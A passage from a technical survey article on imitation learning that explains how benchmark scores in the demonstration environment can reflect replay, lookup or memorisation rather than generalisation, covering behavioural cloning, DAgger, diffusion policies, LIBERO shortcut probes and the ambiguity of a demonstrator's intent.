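# Overfitting in imitation learning: why a score in the demonstration environment says little about generalisation

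## Imitation learning and how it is usually scored

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone else doing it. Engineers use it mainly for robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, where showing the right behaviour tends to be easier than writing a formula that rewards it. The approach goes back to the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a vehicle. According to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026), it is now the main basis of large-scale robot control.

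Researchers usually score the trained program by running it in the same setting, real or simulated, where the demonstrations were recorded. A program can do well on this test by reproducing the recorded behaviour. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the program has learned what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and would still achieve it if, for example, the furniture were moved.

### Policies, environments and demonstrations

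Suppose the owner of a household robot with one arm and a camera wants it to move a mug from the kitchen table to the sink, so they steer the arm through the task fifty times by remote control. Each complete run is an *episode*. The recording of a run, which pairs every camera image with the command the owner gave at that moment, is a *demonstration*.

The standard mathematical description of the robot's situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s (where the arm, the mug and the sink are) and a set of actions a (the motor commands). The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state after an action, and a distribution p₀ gives the probability of each starting state. An episode lasts T steps, the *horizon*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A full definition also includes a reward function, but in imitation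 learning the learner is not given it.

A *policy*, written π(a | s), is a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. In practice it is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and it often works from camera images rather than from the state. The *environment* is the whole process in which the policy acts, and the *demonstration environment* is the one where the owner made the recordings, with its particular kitchen, mug and table height. If the mug is heavier or the sink is on the other side of the room, the dynamics or the starting states differ, so mathematically the robot faces a different decision process. The owner would still call it the same job, because the *demonstrator's intent* is to get a mug into the sink, not to repeat the arm movements in the recordings.

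### The main methods

Behavioural cloning (BC) is the simplest method and the most widely used. It treats the fifty recordings as one heap of state–action pairs, the dataset D, and trains the policy by ordinary supervised learning to predict the owner's action from the observation. The usual loss is

L(θ) = −E₍s,a₎∼D [ log π_θ(a | s) ].

The policy assigns a probability to every action it might take, and the loss is small when it gave a high probability to the action the owner chose. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. It does not measure whether the mug reached the sink.

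Much recent work in robotics uses this recipe at a larger scale. A vision–language–action (VLA) model is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Many current policies predict a short sequence of actions at once, which is called action chunking. Many also use flow matching, a training method in which the network learns to turn random noise into a plausible action sequence. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), explains one attraction of such methods. If some demonstrations grasp a cup by the handle and others by the rim, a policy that averages the two may grasp neither.

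Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are near-optimal, then trains a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, credit the idea to work by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. They criticise IRL for the amount of computation it takes, since many IRL algorithms have to solve a new reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the candidate reward.

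Ho and Ermon's own method, GAIL, skips the separate reward-fitting stage. It trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other is a classifier D (unrelated to the dataset above), which looks at a state–action pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1, high if the pair seems to come from the learner and low if it seems to come from the demonstrator. The two networks pull the following quantity in opposite directions:

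E_π[ log D(s,a) ] + E_π*[ log(1 − D(s,a)) ] − λH(π).

Here π* is the demonstrator's policy, H(π) measures how random the learner's choices are, and λ sets how much that randomness counts. Training adjusts the classifier to increase the expression by telling the two sources apart, and adjusts the policy to reduce it by producing pairs that the classifier labels as the demonstrator's. If λ is zero, the ideal end point is a policy that visits the same states and takes the same actions, in the same proportions, as the demonstrator. Unlike BC, GAIL has to run its policy in the environment many times during training, but its target is still the demonstrator's behaviour in that environment.

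### Compounding error

Suppose the cloned robot closes its gripper a centimetre too far to the left, and the mug tips over. The owner never tipped the mug, so no recording shows what to do next. The policy's next action will probably be a bad one, taking the robot further from anything in the data. This is called compounding error. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) attributes it to a violation of the supervised learning assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. The assumption fails because a policy's own actions determine which inputs it receives.

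They also put a bound on the damage. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let J(π) be the expected total cost over T steps, and let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the demonstrator in states the demonstrator visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

One factor of T arises because a mistake can happen at any step, and the other because a single mistake can spoil all the remaining steps.

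The best-known remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The robot first trains on the owner's demonstrations. It then runs its own policy, tipped mugs and all, while the owner labels each state it reaches with the action the owner would have taken there. Those labelled states join the dataset, the policy trains again on the whole of it, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

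J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1),

where ε_N is the error rate of the best available policy on the states gathered along the way, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Where the expert could put things right within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows roughly as Tε. If the mug shatters, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears.

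Some numbers make the difference plain. Let the mug task take 100 decisions, and let the cloned policy go wrong once in every 1,000 decisions on familiar states. Take the worst case, in which every step after the first mistake is also wrong. The robot gets through the whole episode cleanly with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 90 per cent, and the expected number of bad steps is about 4.9. The bound allows 100² × 0.001 = 10. Now make the task twice as long. The expected number of bad steps rises to about 18.8, nearly four times as many. With the same error rate but a policy that recovers at once from each slip, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. (The comparison flatters DAgger a little, because ε_N covers messier states than ε does and may well be larger.)

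Later papers have found cases both better and worse than the classic result. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the shortfall from a fixed number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to the horizon, rather than quadratically, if the demonstrator is deterministic, the learner uses one network for all time steps, and training uses the log loss given above. Without further assumptions, methods like DAgger cannot improve on that. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that when actions are continuous quantities, such as a robot's motor forces, a smooth, deterministic learner can make errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. The two results are compatible because the first requires the learner to match the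 expert's action exactly most of the time, which is feasible when choosing among a few buttons but not when choosing a real number.

Simchowitz and colleagues found that action chunking and more elaborate random policies can avoid their negative result, which may partly explain their popularity. Experiments by Park and Levine support this, at least for chunking. On two simulated manipulation tasks with practically unlimited fresh demonstrations, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time worked. It is less clear whether compounding error is the whole explanation, since Park and Levine also cite work in which a policy that acts at every step, but on delayed observations, does as well as a chunked one.

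All these results assume that the demonstrations, the error rate and the final cost belong to the same decision process, and this assumption matters most for generalisation. Simchowitz and colleagues state explicitly that the learned policy runs "under the same dynamics". A guarantee that the robot will rarely go wrong in this kitchen therefore implies nothing about a kitchen with the sink on the other side. The same is true of DAgger, because its extra labels cover states the robot reaches by mistake in this same kitchen.

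### The usual test

Ho and Ermon's experiments are fairly typical of how the field came to score its methods. They used nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure run. Most of the tasks used physics from a simulator called MuJoCo, and all used scoring rules from OpenAI's Gym, a public collection of test environments. For each task, Ho and Ermon trained an expert by reinforcement learning on the true scoring rule, recorded it, and trained imitators on varying numbers of recordings. They then ran the imitators in the same task and scored them on a scale where the expert gets 1 and a policy acting at random gets 0. GAIL matched the expert on the humanoid with every dataset size they tried, while BC never got above 0.6. This was a real advance in learning to reproduce difficult behaviour, but nothing about the task changed between the recording and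 the test.

Only the starting state changes between episodes, and usually not by much. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, each episode begins with the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, conclude that the agent "is not required to generalise". Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, measured how far new starting states differ from the training data. They drew 100,000 starting states for several common tasks and compared each with the training data. In CartPole, the average gap was under 0.01 for each of the four quantities. They list the most common benchmarks as CartPole, the similar MountainCar, the simulated walkers Ant and Humanoid, and Atari video games. They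 object that the Atari games, too, use the same conditions for testing as for training.

In robot manipulation, the most popular benchmark is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with written instructions. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. Those papers report the *success rate*, the share of test episodes in which the policy completes the task. The policies are far larger than those of 2016, but the training data still cover the test conditions or lie close to them.

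Testing a policy on fresh starting states drawn from p₀ is similar to testing an image classifier on photographs held out from training. The classifier cannot pass by memorising its training photographs, because the test uses ones it has not seen. But CartPole's starting states vary much less than photographs do. A new start has the same pole tilted a fraction of a degree further, whereas a new photograph can show a different dog in a different garden.

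*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) considers a distribution over all the versions of a task that a robot might meet, such as those with different kitchens, mugs and tables. Demonstrations from one kitchen are then a training set with a single example, however many times the owner repeats the task, and testing the robot in that kitchen means testing it on that same example.

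Researchers can hold back some demonstrations and measure the BC loss on them, as with photographs, but this loss is a poor predictor of whether the robot will complete the task. Gao and colleagues warn that low error in predicting the demonstrator's actions does not guarantee success once the policy is in control. Running the policy is a better test of competence, but people usually run it in the demonstration environment, which is a weak test of generalisation.

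### Three things called overfitting

Loosely, overfitting means doing well on a test for reasons that do not apply in other situations. In imitation learning, the word covers at least three problems, and a policy can have one without the others.

*Sample overfitting* means doing better on the fixed test cases than on fresh cases drawn in the same way. A developer risks it by testing every new version of the robot on the same twenty mug positions and keeping whichever does best. Jiang and colleagues tested for it on LIBERO by drawing new starting states with the benchmark's own generator and running each of three policies 10,000 times. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that sample overfitting is not the benchmark's problem.

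*Distribution overfitting* means that a policy does well in the narrow range a test covers but worse elsewhere in the range of its training data. For example, the owner has demonstrated with the mug all over the table, but the test always puts it near the edge, and the robot fumbles when the mug is in the middle. Jiang and colleagues found a clear case in CALVIN, a benchmark that gives a simulated arm chains of five instructions and counts how many it completes. The blocks start in many positions in the training data, but the official test always uses the same ones. When the researchers drew test positions from the training range instead, a policy called X-VLA fell from 4.17 tasks completed to 3.14, and two other policies fell by 0.75 and 0.50.

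*Failure to generalise to a changed setting* occurs when a policy fails in conditions unlike any in its training data, such as when the mug is now on a shelf or has been replaced by a bowl. Such conditions are called *out-of-distribution*. When Toyer and colleagues write that imitation algorithms "overfit significantly" to the context of the demonstrations, they chiefly mean this kind of failure. It is also the hardest of the three to detect from an ordinary score, because drawing more test cases from the original setting cannot reveal it.

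Overfitting usually means that loss on held-out data rises while training loss keeps falling, but this definition is less useful in imitation learning than one might expect. Park and Levine trained cloned policies well past that point on two simulated tasks and found that success generally did not drop. The final policies did substantially better than those saved when held-out loss was lowest. One explanation they suggest, but did not test directly, is that an overfitted policy follows the nearest recorded movement more closely and so avoids drifting into unfamiliar states. If so, copying the recordings can raise the score in the demonstration environment.

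### Standard and robust imitation learning

Toyer and colleagues distinguish between standard and robust imitation learning. In *standard* imitation learning, the policy has to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations were given. In *robust* imitation learning, the policy gets a few demonstrations in one environment and has to achieve the same goal in others, which may look different, behave differently or require different movements. GAIL and DAgger were designed for the standard problem, so it was reasonable for their papers to test them on it.

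The household robot's owner, however, has the robust problem. Mugs break and tables move, and a robot that needed a new afternoon of demonstrations after each change would be little help. A benchmark that measures progress on this problem has to keep the goal fixed and change the setting between demonstration and test. Toyer and colleagues built MAGICAL to do this. Each changed version of the task is a *test variant*, and each kind of change, such as changing the colour or number of objects, is an *axis of variation*.

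## How a policy can score well by replaying and looking up demonstrations

If the mug always starts within a few millimetres of where it stood in the recordings, the household robot could play back one recording with its camera switched off and still get the mug to the sink most of the time. Some common benchmark tasks come close to allowing this. Many others require a policy to react to what it observes, but it may only need to recognise the most similar recorded moment and copy what the demonstrator did next. A policy that has to carry out many tasks may need the written instruction only to tell them apart, and a task number would do that just as well.

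### Replaying one recording

A policy is *open-loop* if it performs a fixed list of actions without observing their results, and *closed-loop* if each new observation can change what it does next. Gavenski and Rodrigues tried open-loop replay, perhaps the crudest form of imitation, on MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The score falls by one point each time step, so a score of −105 means the car escaped after 105 steps. The task counts as solved at an average score of −110.

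They recorded one expert run and repeated its actions in order in 100 new episodes. The average score was −104.87, which counts as solved and is slightly better than the −106.45 they report for the recording itself. A single episode cannot score a fraction of a point, so −106.45 is presumably an average. The replay has no information about where the car is, but it succeeds because the car starts almost where it started before. Across their 100,000 new starting states, the car's position and speed each differed from the training data by about 0.001 on average. Small timing errors probably matter little as well, since a push that comes a moment early or late still adds speed.

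Gavenski and Rodrigues say that repeating one recorded sequence also gave results comparable to the expert's in CartPole, but this claim is less reliable than the MountainCar result. They give no figures, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the physics. An upright pole is unstable, so a small difference in its starting angle grows quickly unless the policy corrects for it. In the linearised equations of Gym's version, a difference of 0.01 radians grows to the 12-degree limit, where the episode ends, in about 50 of a possible 500 steps.

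### Copying the nearest recorded state

New starting states lie further from the recorded ones in the simulated walking tasks. The average gap per state variable is 0.22 in Hopper, 0.32 in Walker-2D and 0.74 in HalfCheetah. These averages lump joint angles together with speeds, so they do not settle whether an action copied from the recordings would still work. On Hopper, a one-legged figure that earns points for moving forward without falling over, Gavenski and Rodrigues simply tried it. At every step their policy searched the recordings for the state closest to the current one and performed the action the expert had taken there:

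π(s) = a_j, where j is the value of i that minimises the distance between s and s_i.

Here s_i and a_i are the i-th recorded state and action. This policy scored 3530 on average and the expert scored 3536.

Lookup is much more capable than replay because it is closed-loop. If the hopper leans too far forward, the search finds a moment when the expert was also leaning forward and returns the action the expert took. The method suits this task because the hopper passes through similar postures on every hop. Gavenski and Rodrigues also blame lenient scoring, under which a policy can score well even when its actions are slightly off.

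One could object that nearest-neighbour lookup is a perfectly respectable learning method, and that copying the expert is exactly what standard imitation learning asks for. Both points are fair, but researchers often use scores on tasks like Hopper to argue that a network has learned the underlying task and will generalise to new starts. The lookup policy has no trained parameters at all. A network that scores 3530 may have learned something more general than a table of stored states, but its score gives no sign of it. (Labyrinth, the maze benchmark that Gavenski and Rodrigues built in response, changes the walls so that copying the nearest state is no longer enough.)

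### Diffusion policies as lookup tables

Hopper's state is a short list of numbers, so it is easy to tell which of two recorded states is closer to the current one. Camera images are harder to compare. Moving a lamp changes thousands of pixels in a photograph of a kitchen, so a robot that looks up demonstrations by image needs a way to ignore the lamp. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that diffusion policies, a popular kind of neural network, learn to do this kind of lookup and little else.

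Their subject is Diffusion Policy, which Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced in 2023. Like the flow-matching policies, it turns random noise into a short sequence of actions. One cleaning step is

x^(k−1) = α( x^k − γ ε_θ(x^k, k) + fresh noise ).

Here x^k is the action sequence with k denoising steps left, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise in it. The constant γ sets how much of that estimate to subtract, and α rescales the result. The network also receives the camera images, so the position of a cup can influence the resulting movement.

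There are good reasons to expect such a network to memorise. He and colleagues point out that a typical diffusion policy has over 100 million parameters and trains on 50 to 200 demonstrations, while image generators of similar size train on billions of pictures. They also cite work on image generation which found that the training objective has an exact best solution, and that this solution can only reproduce training examples. In its simplest form, the best guess at the clean sequence behind a noisy x is a weighted average of the recorded sequences a_i:

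x̂ = Σ w_i a_i, with w_i proportional to exp( −‖x − a_i‖² / 2σ² ),

where σ is the amount of noise remaining. Suppose there are two recordings, one with the gripper closing at 0 cm and the other at 10 cm, and the noisy value is currently 4 cm. With σ at 10 cm the weights are nearly equal and the guess is 4.75 cm. Once σ has fallen to 1 cm, the nearer recording has practically all the weight and the guess is 0. The process therefore ends on one of the recordings and not between them.

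*Closed-form* policies copy explicitly from the demonstrations. In *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026), the robot fetches the recorded moments whose observations most resemble the current one and runs the denoising calculation on those alone, with no trained denoising network. One setting controls how similar an observation has to be for its actions to count. Another controls how freely the calculation blends actions. Low values lead to memorisation, and high values smooth the movements too much.

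A trained network only approximates the ideal solution, so it could in principle fill in the gaps between recordings. He et al. first tested this on a toy problem in which a network had to generate points on a star-shaped outline. A network of about 9.5 million parameters trained on 20 points reproduced roughly those 20 points. With 100,000 training points, a network of the same size recovered the whole star. On other shapes, a large network trained on little data sometimes interpolated where the training points were close together, so memorisation is a matter of degree.

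#### The cup experiment

They then trained a diffusion policy, using the standard code, to make a robot arm grasp a cup. The training set had 30 demonstrations, one for each of 30 evenly spaced cup positions, with an empty square left in the middle of the workspace. The policy used a fixed camera and another on the robot's wrist. After checking that it could reproduce the 30 demonstrations, the researchers

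- placed the cup between the training positions,
- moved it slowly across the empty square,
- moved it gradually out of the fixed camera's view, and
- left it at a training position but added a roll of tape or a hammer, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

To measure copying, they compared the robot's path τʳ with the closest recorded path τ¹ and the second-closest τ²:

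S = 1 − s(τʳ, τ¹) / s(τ¹, τ²),

where s is the average distance between matching points on two paths. An exact copy scores 1. A path halfway between the two recordings scores 0.5. If the two recordings are 6 cm apart, for example, a robot that stays 3 mm from one of them scores 0.95.

A policy that generalised its actions should have produced in-between movements for in-between cups, and something erratic for the cat. He and colleagues report that in every scenario the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its training sequences. With the cup between training positions, the robot followed one of the four neighbouring recordings. When there were distracting objects, it tended to fall back on the same one or two recordings. Even with a picture of a cat or a dog in place of the fixed camera's view, the movement closely matched a recorded one. (The wrist camera was still working, so the policy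 was not completely blind to the real scene.)

The similarity score slightly favours the memorisation hypothesis, because it depends on how far apart the recordings are. With recordings 6 cm apart, a policy that shifted its grasp by 6 mm to meet the cup would still score 0.9, which would look like copying even though the shift might decide whether the grasp succeeds. The score also measures only resemblance, as He and colleagues stress. They do not claim that the copied movement suited the situation.

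#### An explicit table

If the network is in effect a lookup table, an actual lookup table should perform about as well. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). A small image encoder is trained to give similar codes to two distorted versions of the same recorded frame and different codes to different frames, so it learns to ignore things like lighting. The system stores a code for every frame in the demonstrations. As the robot runs, the system encodes the current view, finds the most similar stored code, and performs the recorded actions that followed that frame. If the similarity of the best match falls below a threshold, the system reports that the scene is unfamiliar.

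In the robot trials, both ALT and the diffusion policy completed every grasp at the training positions. ALT took about 0.009 seconds per decision and used 45.5 megabytes of memory, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 gigabytes. A cruder lookup table that compared raw pixels picked the right recording for every training position but completed only 63.3 per cent of the grasps, which suggests that success depends mostly on encoding the image well.

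This comparison shows that a lookup table can match a diffusion policy's score in the demonstration environment, which is the point that matters for benchmarks, but it does not show that the two would fail in the same way outside it. The researchers measured completion rates with the cup in positions from the demonstrations, where a table containing those demonstrations ought to succeed. For the scenes with distractors, they checked whether each method picked the right recording, with the cup still at a training position. They report no success rates for cups in new positions.

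He and colleagues also tested whether the overfitting was avoidable. They held back a third of the data and found that the loss on it was lowest at around training step 650, when the policy still could not reproduce even the movements it had trained on. This agrees with Park and Levine's finding that cloned policies do better when they train well past the point of lowest held-out loss. It is weaker evidence for memorisation, because the policy would also perform badly at step 650 if it had simply had too little training.

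#### How far the finding extends

*Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the 2026 version of the paper, narrowed the claim by comparing three kinds of policy on the same data. Diffusion Policy memorised, and was surprisingly robust to unfamiliar images. ACT, which uses a transformer to predict chunks of actions, interpolated between recordings but performed poorly on unfamiliar images. GR00T, a VLA model with a lot of prior training on other data, interpolated and was also robust. The accompanying slides by He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) qualify the GR00T result, describing a mix of interpolation and memorisation in unfamiliar scenes.

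Imitation learning therefore does not always lead to memorisation, even with only a few dozen demonstrations. He and colleagues tested their explicit lookup table only on small datasets, and they expect that it would probably not scale to large ones. They also expect diffusion policies to generalise more as training sets grow.

Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Much Ado About Noising* that a lightweight policy that predicts actions by ordinary regression, in two steps, essentially matches flow-based policies. This gives a different reason to doubt that the complexity of flow-based policies explains their scores. It suggests that modelling the full distribution of possible actions matters less for performance than many researchers had assumed. The result does not confirm the memorisation account, because the regression policy is not a lookup table.

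### LIBERO and the task number

The tasks considered so far each had a single goal. A VLA model also has to work out from the instruction which goal the person wants. LIBERO, the benchmark that researchers most often use to test this, began with a different purpose. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, designed it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should not forget the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the arm and a logical test of success, such as whether the bottle is in the basket. Liu and colleagues grouped the tasks into suites:

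- *LIBERO-Spatial* has ten tasks that all involve putting a bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, and only their location shows which one the instruction means.
- *LIBERO-Object* has ten tasks, each with a different object to pick up and place.
- *LIBERO-Goal* has ten tasks with the same objects in the same layout but a different goal each time.
- *LIBERO-100* mixes all of these. Its ten longest tasks form LIBERO-Long, which papers usually report as the fourth suite, and the other 90 serve as extra training data.

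The name of each LIBERO suite describes how the tasks within it differ from one another, so a high score on LIBERO-Spatial need not demonstrate spatial generalisation. Researchers currently train a policy on demonstrations of the same tasks they test it on. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), who present a modified version of the benchmark in *LIBERO-PRO*, report that the instruction, background, objects and goal stay the same between training and test. Only the objects' starting positions shift, by amounts they describe as too small to see.

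An early result suggested that the instructions might not matter much either. Liu and colleagues usually fed the policy a language model's encoding of the instruction, but in one experiment on LIBERO-Long they replaced the instruction with a label such as "Task 5". Success on each new task, averaged over the course of learning it, was 0.50 with the labels and between 0.46 and 0.52 with three encodings of the real instructions. None of the differences were statistically significant. Liu and colleagues explained that the encodings served mainly to distinguish one task from another, and they called for better ways of using the meaning of the text.

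### A small policy that cannot read

Jiang and colleagues used this observation to test the benchmark itself. They call a policy a *shortcut* if it reaches a high score without the ability that the score is meant to measure. Shortcuts had already appeared in other fields. Jiang and colleagues cite an early set of questions about photographs, in which a program that always said yes could correctly answer 87 per cent of the questions beginning "Do you see a...".

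The robotics probe is a deliberately small and simple policy with about 90 million parameters. It combines a general-purpose image encoder with a small network that outputs actions, and uses no large-scale training on robot data and no diffusion. On LIBERO it has no language encoder. It receives the task's number, which selects one of a list of vectors that start out random and are learned during training. In LIBERO-Goal, the policy needs some information about the task because the opening scene looks the same for all ten tasks, and a number from one to ten is enough.

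The results below compare this probe with a widely cited large policy and with the best result Jiang and colleagues found in the literature, excluding policies with extra reinforcement learning training. CALVIN scores are the average number of tasks completed out of five, and the other scores are success rates.

| Benchmark | Small probe | Widely cited large policy | Best reported |
|---|---|---|---|
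| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, training and test in scene D | 3.12 | 2.83 | 4.52 |
| CALVIN, training in A–C, test in D | 3.24 | 2.48 | 4.78 |
| CALVIN, training in A–D, test in D | 3.87 | 4.09 | 4.80 |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, plain scenes | 60.4% | 72.8% | 95.8% |
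| RoboTwin 2.0, varied scenes | 59.4% | 72.8% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 49.6% | 79.2% |

Although the probe cannot read, it beat OpenVLA, a VLA model with about 7 billion parameters, on all four LIBERO suites. On three of them it came within a percentage point of the best reported result. These scores are somewhat inflated because Jiang and colleagues saved several versions of the probe during training and reported whichever did best on the test itself. LIBERO permits this because it has no separate validation set. The versions from the end of training averaged 95.1 per cent instead of 97.6, which is still very high.

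The probe has no input for an instruction, so it could not follow a new one. But it acts on live camera images rather than replaying a recording, and Jiang and colleagues did not test it on altered LIBERO scenes. It also showed some ability to generalise on CALVIN, completing an average of 3.24 of the five tasks in a fourth table scene after training in three others. The probe shows that a policy can do well on LIBERO without language understanding, large-scale robot training or billions of parameters. It very plausibly lacks general manipulation ability too, but the evidence for that is less direct.

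These results don't show that the large models at the top of the table only memorise. Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that someone can pass by memorising the answers, but some of the people who pass such a test are good drivers. A score is evidence of an ability to the extent that policies with the ability are more likely to reach it than policies without it. If both kinds get about 98 per cent, a score of 98 doesn't help tell them apart, and separating them requires a different test, such as LIBERO-PRO or the similar LIBERO-Plus.

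The lower scores on the other benchmarks are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they appear, because one small policy's failure does not rule out every other shortcut. The clearest example is SimplerEnv, where policies are usually trained on recordings of real robots but tested in a simulator. The instructions in those recordings do not come from a short fixed list, so Jiang and colleagues gave the probe a text encoder in place of the task number. It scored zero. They then recorded 120 scripted demonstrations for each of the four tasks inside the simulator, with objects within 2.5 millimetres of the official test positions along each axis, and trained an even smaller policy for each task. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, compared with 92 for X-VLA, a model with broad training on real and simulated robots. This shortcut was possible because SimplerEnv places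 no limits on where the training data come from.

RoboTwin 2.0 is a set of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, with varied backgrounds, lighting, table heights and clutter. Jiang and colleagues attribute the probe's weaker performance there to the greater variety of objects and scenes. They may be right, but the probe did no better in plain scenes than in varied ones, so changes in appearance during the test did not cause the weaker performance. Its results also varied widely between tasks. It grabbed a roller every time but placed a stapler on a pad only about one time in twenty. Some tasks may require more precision than a small network can manage, which would make the benchmark difficult without making it a better test of understanding.

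### Where copying is enough

Memorised actions with live camera feedback may be enough for some jobs. A robot in a packing plant may handle the same part, in the same tray, under the same lights, for years. Its test conditions are then the same as its working conditions, so a success rate measured there tells the plant's owner what they need to know. If a lookup table does the job in a hundredth of a second on a cheap computer, there is little reason to insist on a policy that generalises.

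An explicit table also has an advantage over a network that memorises unintentionally, because it can detect when nothing in its memory resembles the current camera image. The threshold for this needs some tuning. In the cup experiment, one version of ALT rejected all seven altered scenes with a strict threshold. With a looser one, it rejected two and found the right recording for the other five. The diffusion policy had no such check, so when it picked the wrong recording in two of the seven scenes, it carried on.

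## Why demonstrations from one setting leave the intention open

Suppose a small wheeled robot sits in a square arena, next to a red square block in the bottom right corner. A person steers the robot through the same job ten times, each time pushing the block to the top left corner. Toyer and colleagues include a very similar task in MAGICAL and give full marks if the block finishes in the top left eighth of the arena. A policy trained on the ten recordings could end up following any of these rules:

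- *Replay:* repeat the recorded motor commands.
- *Coordinates:* drive to the spot where the block stood, then to the top left corner, correcting any drift on the way.
- *Red:* find the red thing and push it to the corner.
- *Square:* find the square thing and push it to the corner.
- *Any block:* push whatever block is there to the corner.

In the demonstration environment, all five rules lead to the same movements and the same score. They come apart only when the setting changes.

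| Rule | Block starts elsewhere | Block is yellow | Block is a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Misses the block | Works | Works, unless the circle slips away |
| Coordinates | Misses the block | Works | Works, unless the circle slips away |
| Red | Works | Finds nothing red to push | Works |
| Square | Works | Works | Finds nothing square to push |
| Any block | Works | Works | Works |

Moving the block rules out replay and coordinates, recolouring it rules out red, and reshaping it rules out square. Telling replay from coordinates takes another change, such as weaker motors. A replaying robot would then stop short of the corner, while a robot steering by coordinates would keep driving until it got there. Each of the four narrower rules passes two of the three tests, so a policy that averages 67 per cent could be following any of them.

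"Any block" is the right answer only if the person wanted the arena's block in the corner, whatever it looked like. If they were sorting out the red blocks, the red rule is correct, and a robot that pushes a yellow block has made a mistake. The ten recordings don't show which of these the person intended. A human observer would probably guess right, but only by drawing on experience of why people move things around. Toyer and colleagues chose their demonstrations so that a person could work out the goal from them. They expect algorithms to need more information about what the demonstrator wanted than demonstrations of a single task provide.

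More recordings of the same kind would not help. By Bayes' rule, the relative probability of two rules after seeing the dataset D is

P(red | D) / P(square | D) = [ P(D | red) / P(D | square) ] × [ P(red) / P(square) ].

Both rules predict the recorded actions equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1, whether D holds ten recordings or ten thousand. The learner finishes with whatever preference it had at the start. A single recording in which the person pushes a yellow square would change the ratio enormously. (Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since many different reward functions can make the same demonstrations optimal.)

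### What the recordings constrain

Because the behavioural cloning loss covers only recorded states, two policies can have the same loss and choose opposite actions in every state the demonstrator never visited. A policy's compounding errors take it into such states. With a yellow block, the robot starts in one before making any error, because the first camera image is already unlike anything in the data.

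Knowing more about the demonstration environment does not settle what the expert intends. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) considers learners that know the environment's exact dynamics, or that can act in it and ask the expert what to do. But like the guarantees for cloning and DAgger, it measures their success only in that same decision process. A learner that knows exactly how a red square slides across the floor still does not know what the expert would do with a yellow circle. It could find out by asking the expert, but only if a yellow circle appeared in the environment.

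A neural network still has to output some action in an unfamiliar state. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of the same network's parameters do equally well on the training data but differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random initial parameters, and partly on the network's *inductive biases*, the patterns it tends to learn most readily.

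### How many environments a guarantee needs

Statistical learning theory offers another way to see why one environment is too few. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on how badly a policy can do in new environments, given how it did in N training environments. An environment here might be one particular mug in one position on the table, or one arrangement of furniture in a room. Let the cost of a run lie between 0 and 1, with 0 for complete success. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments,

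C_𝒟(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √( [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ) ] / 2N ).

C_𝒟(P) is the expected cost in new environments, and C_S(P) is the average cost in the N training environments. The robot draws its policy from P, a probability distribution over policies. P₀ is the distribution before training in those N environments, and the KL term measures how far that training has moved P from P₀. The theorem is a PAC-Bayes bound, and it requires the training environments to be independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones.

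To see what the bound is worth, take the most favourable case, in which training has not moved the distribution at all (KL = 0), and let δ be 0.01. The square root then has these values:

| Training environments (N) | Amount added to the training cost |
|---|---|
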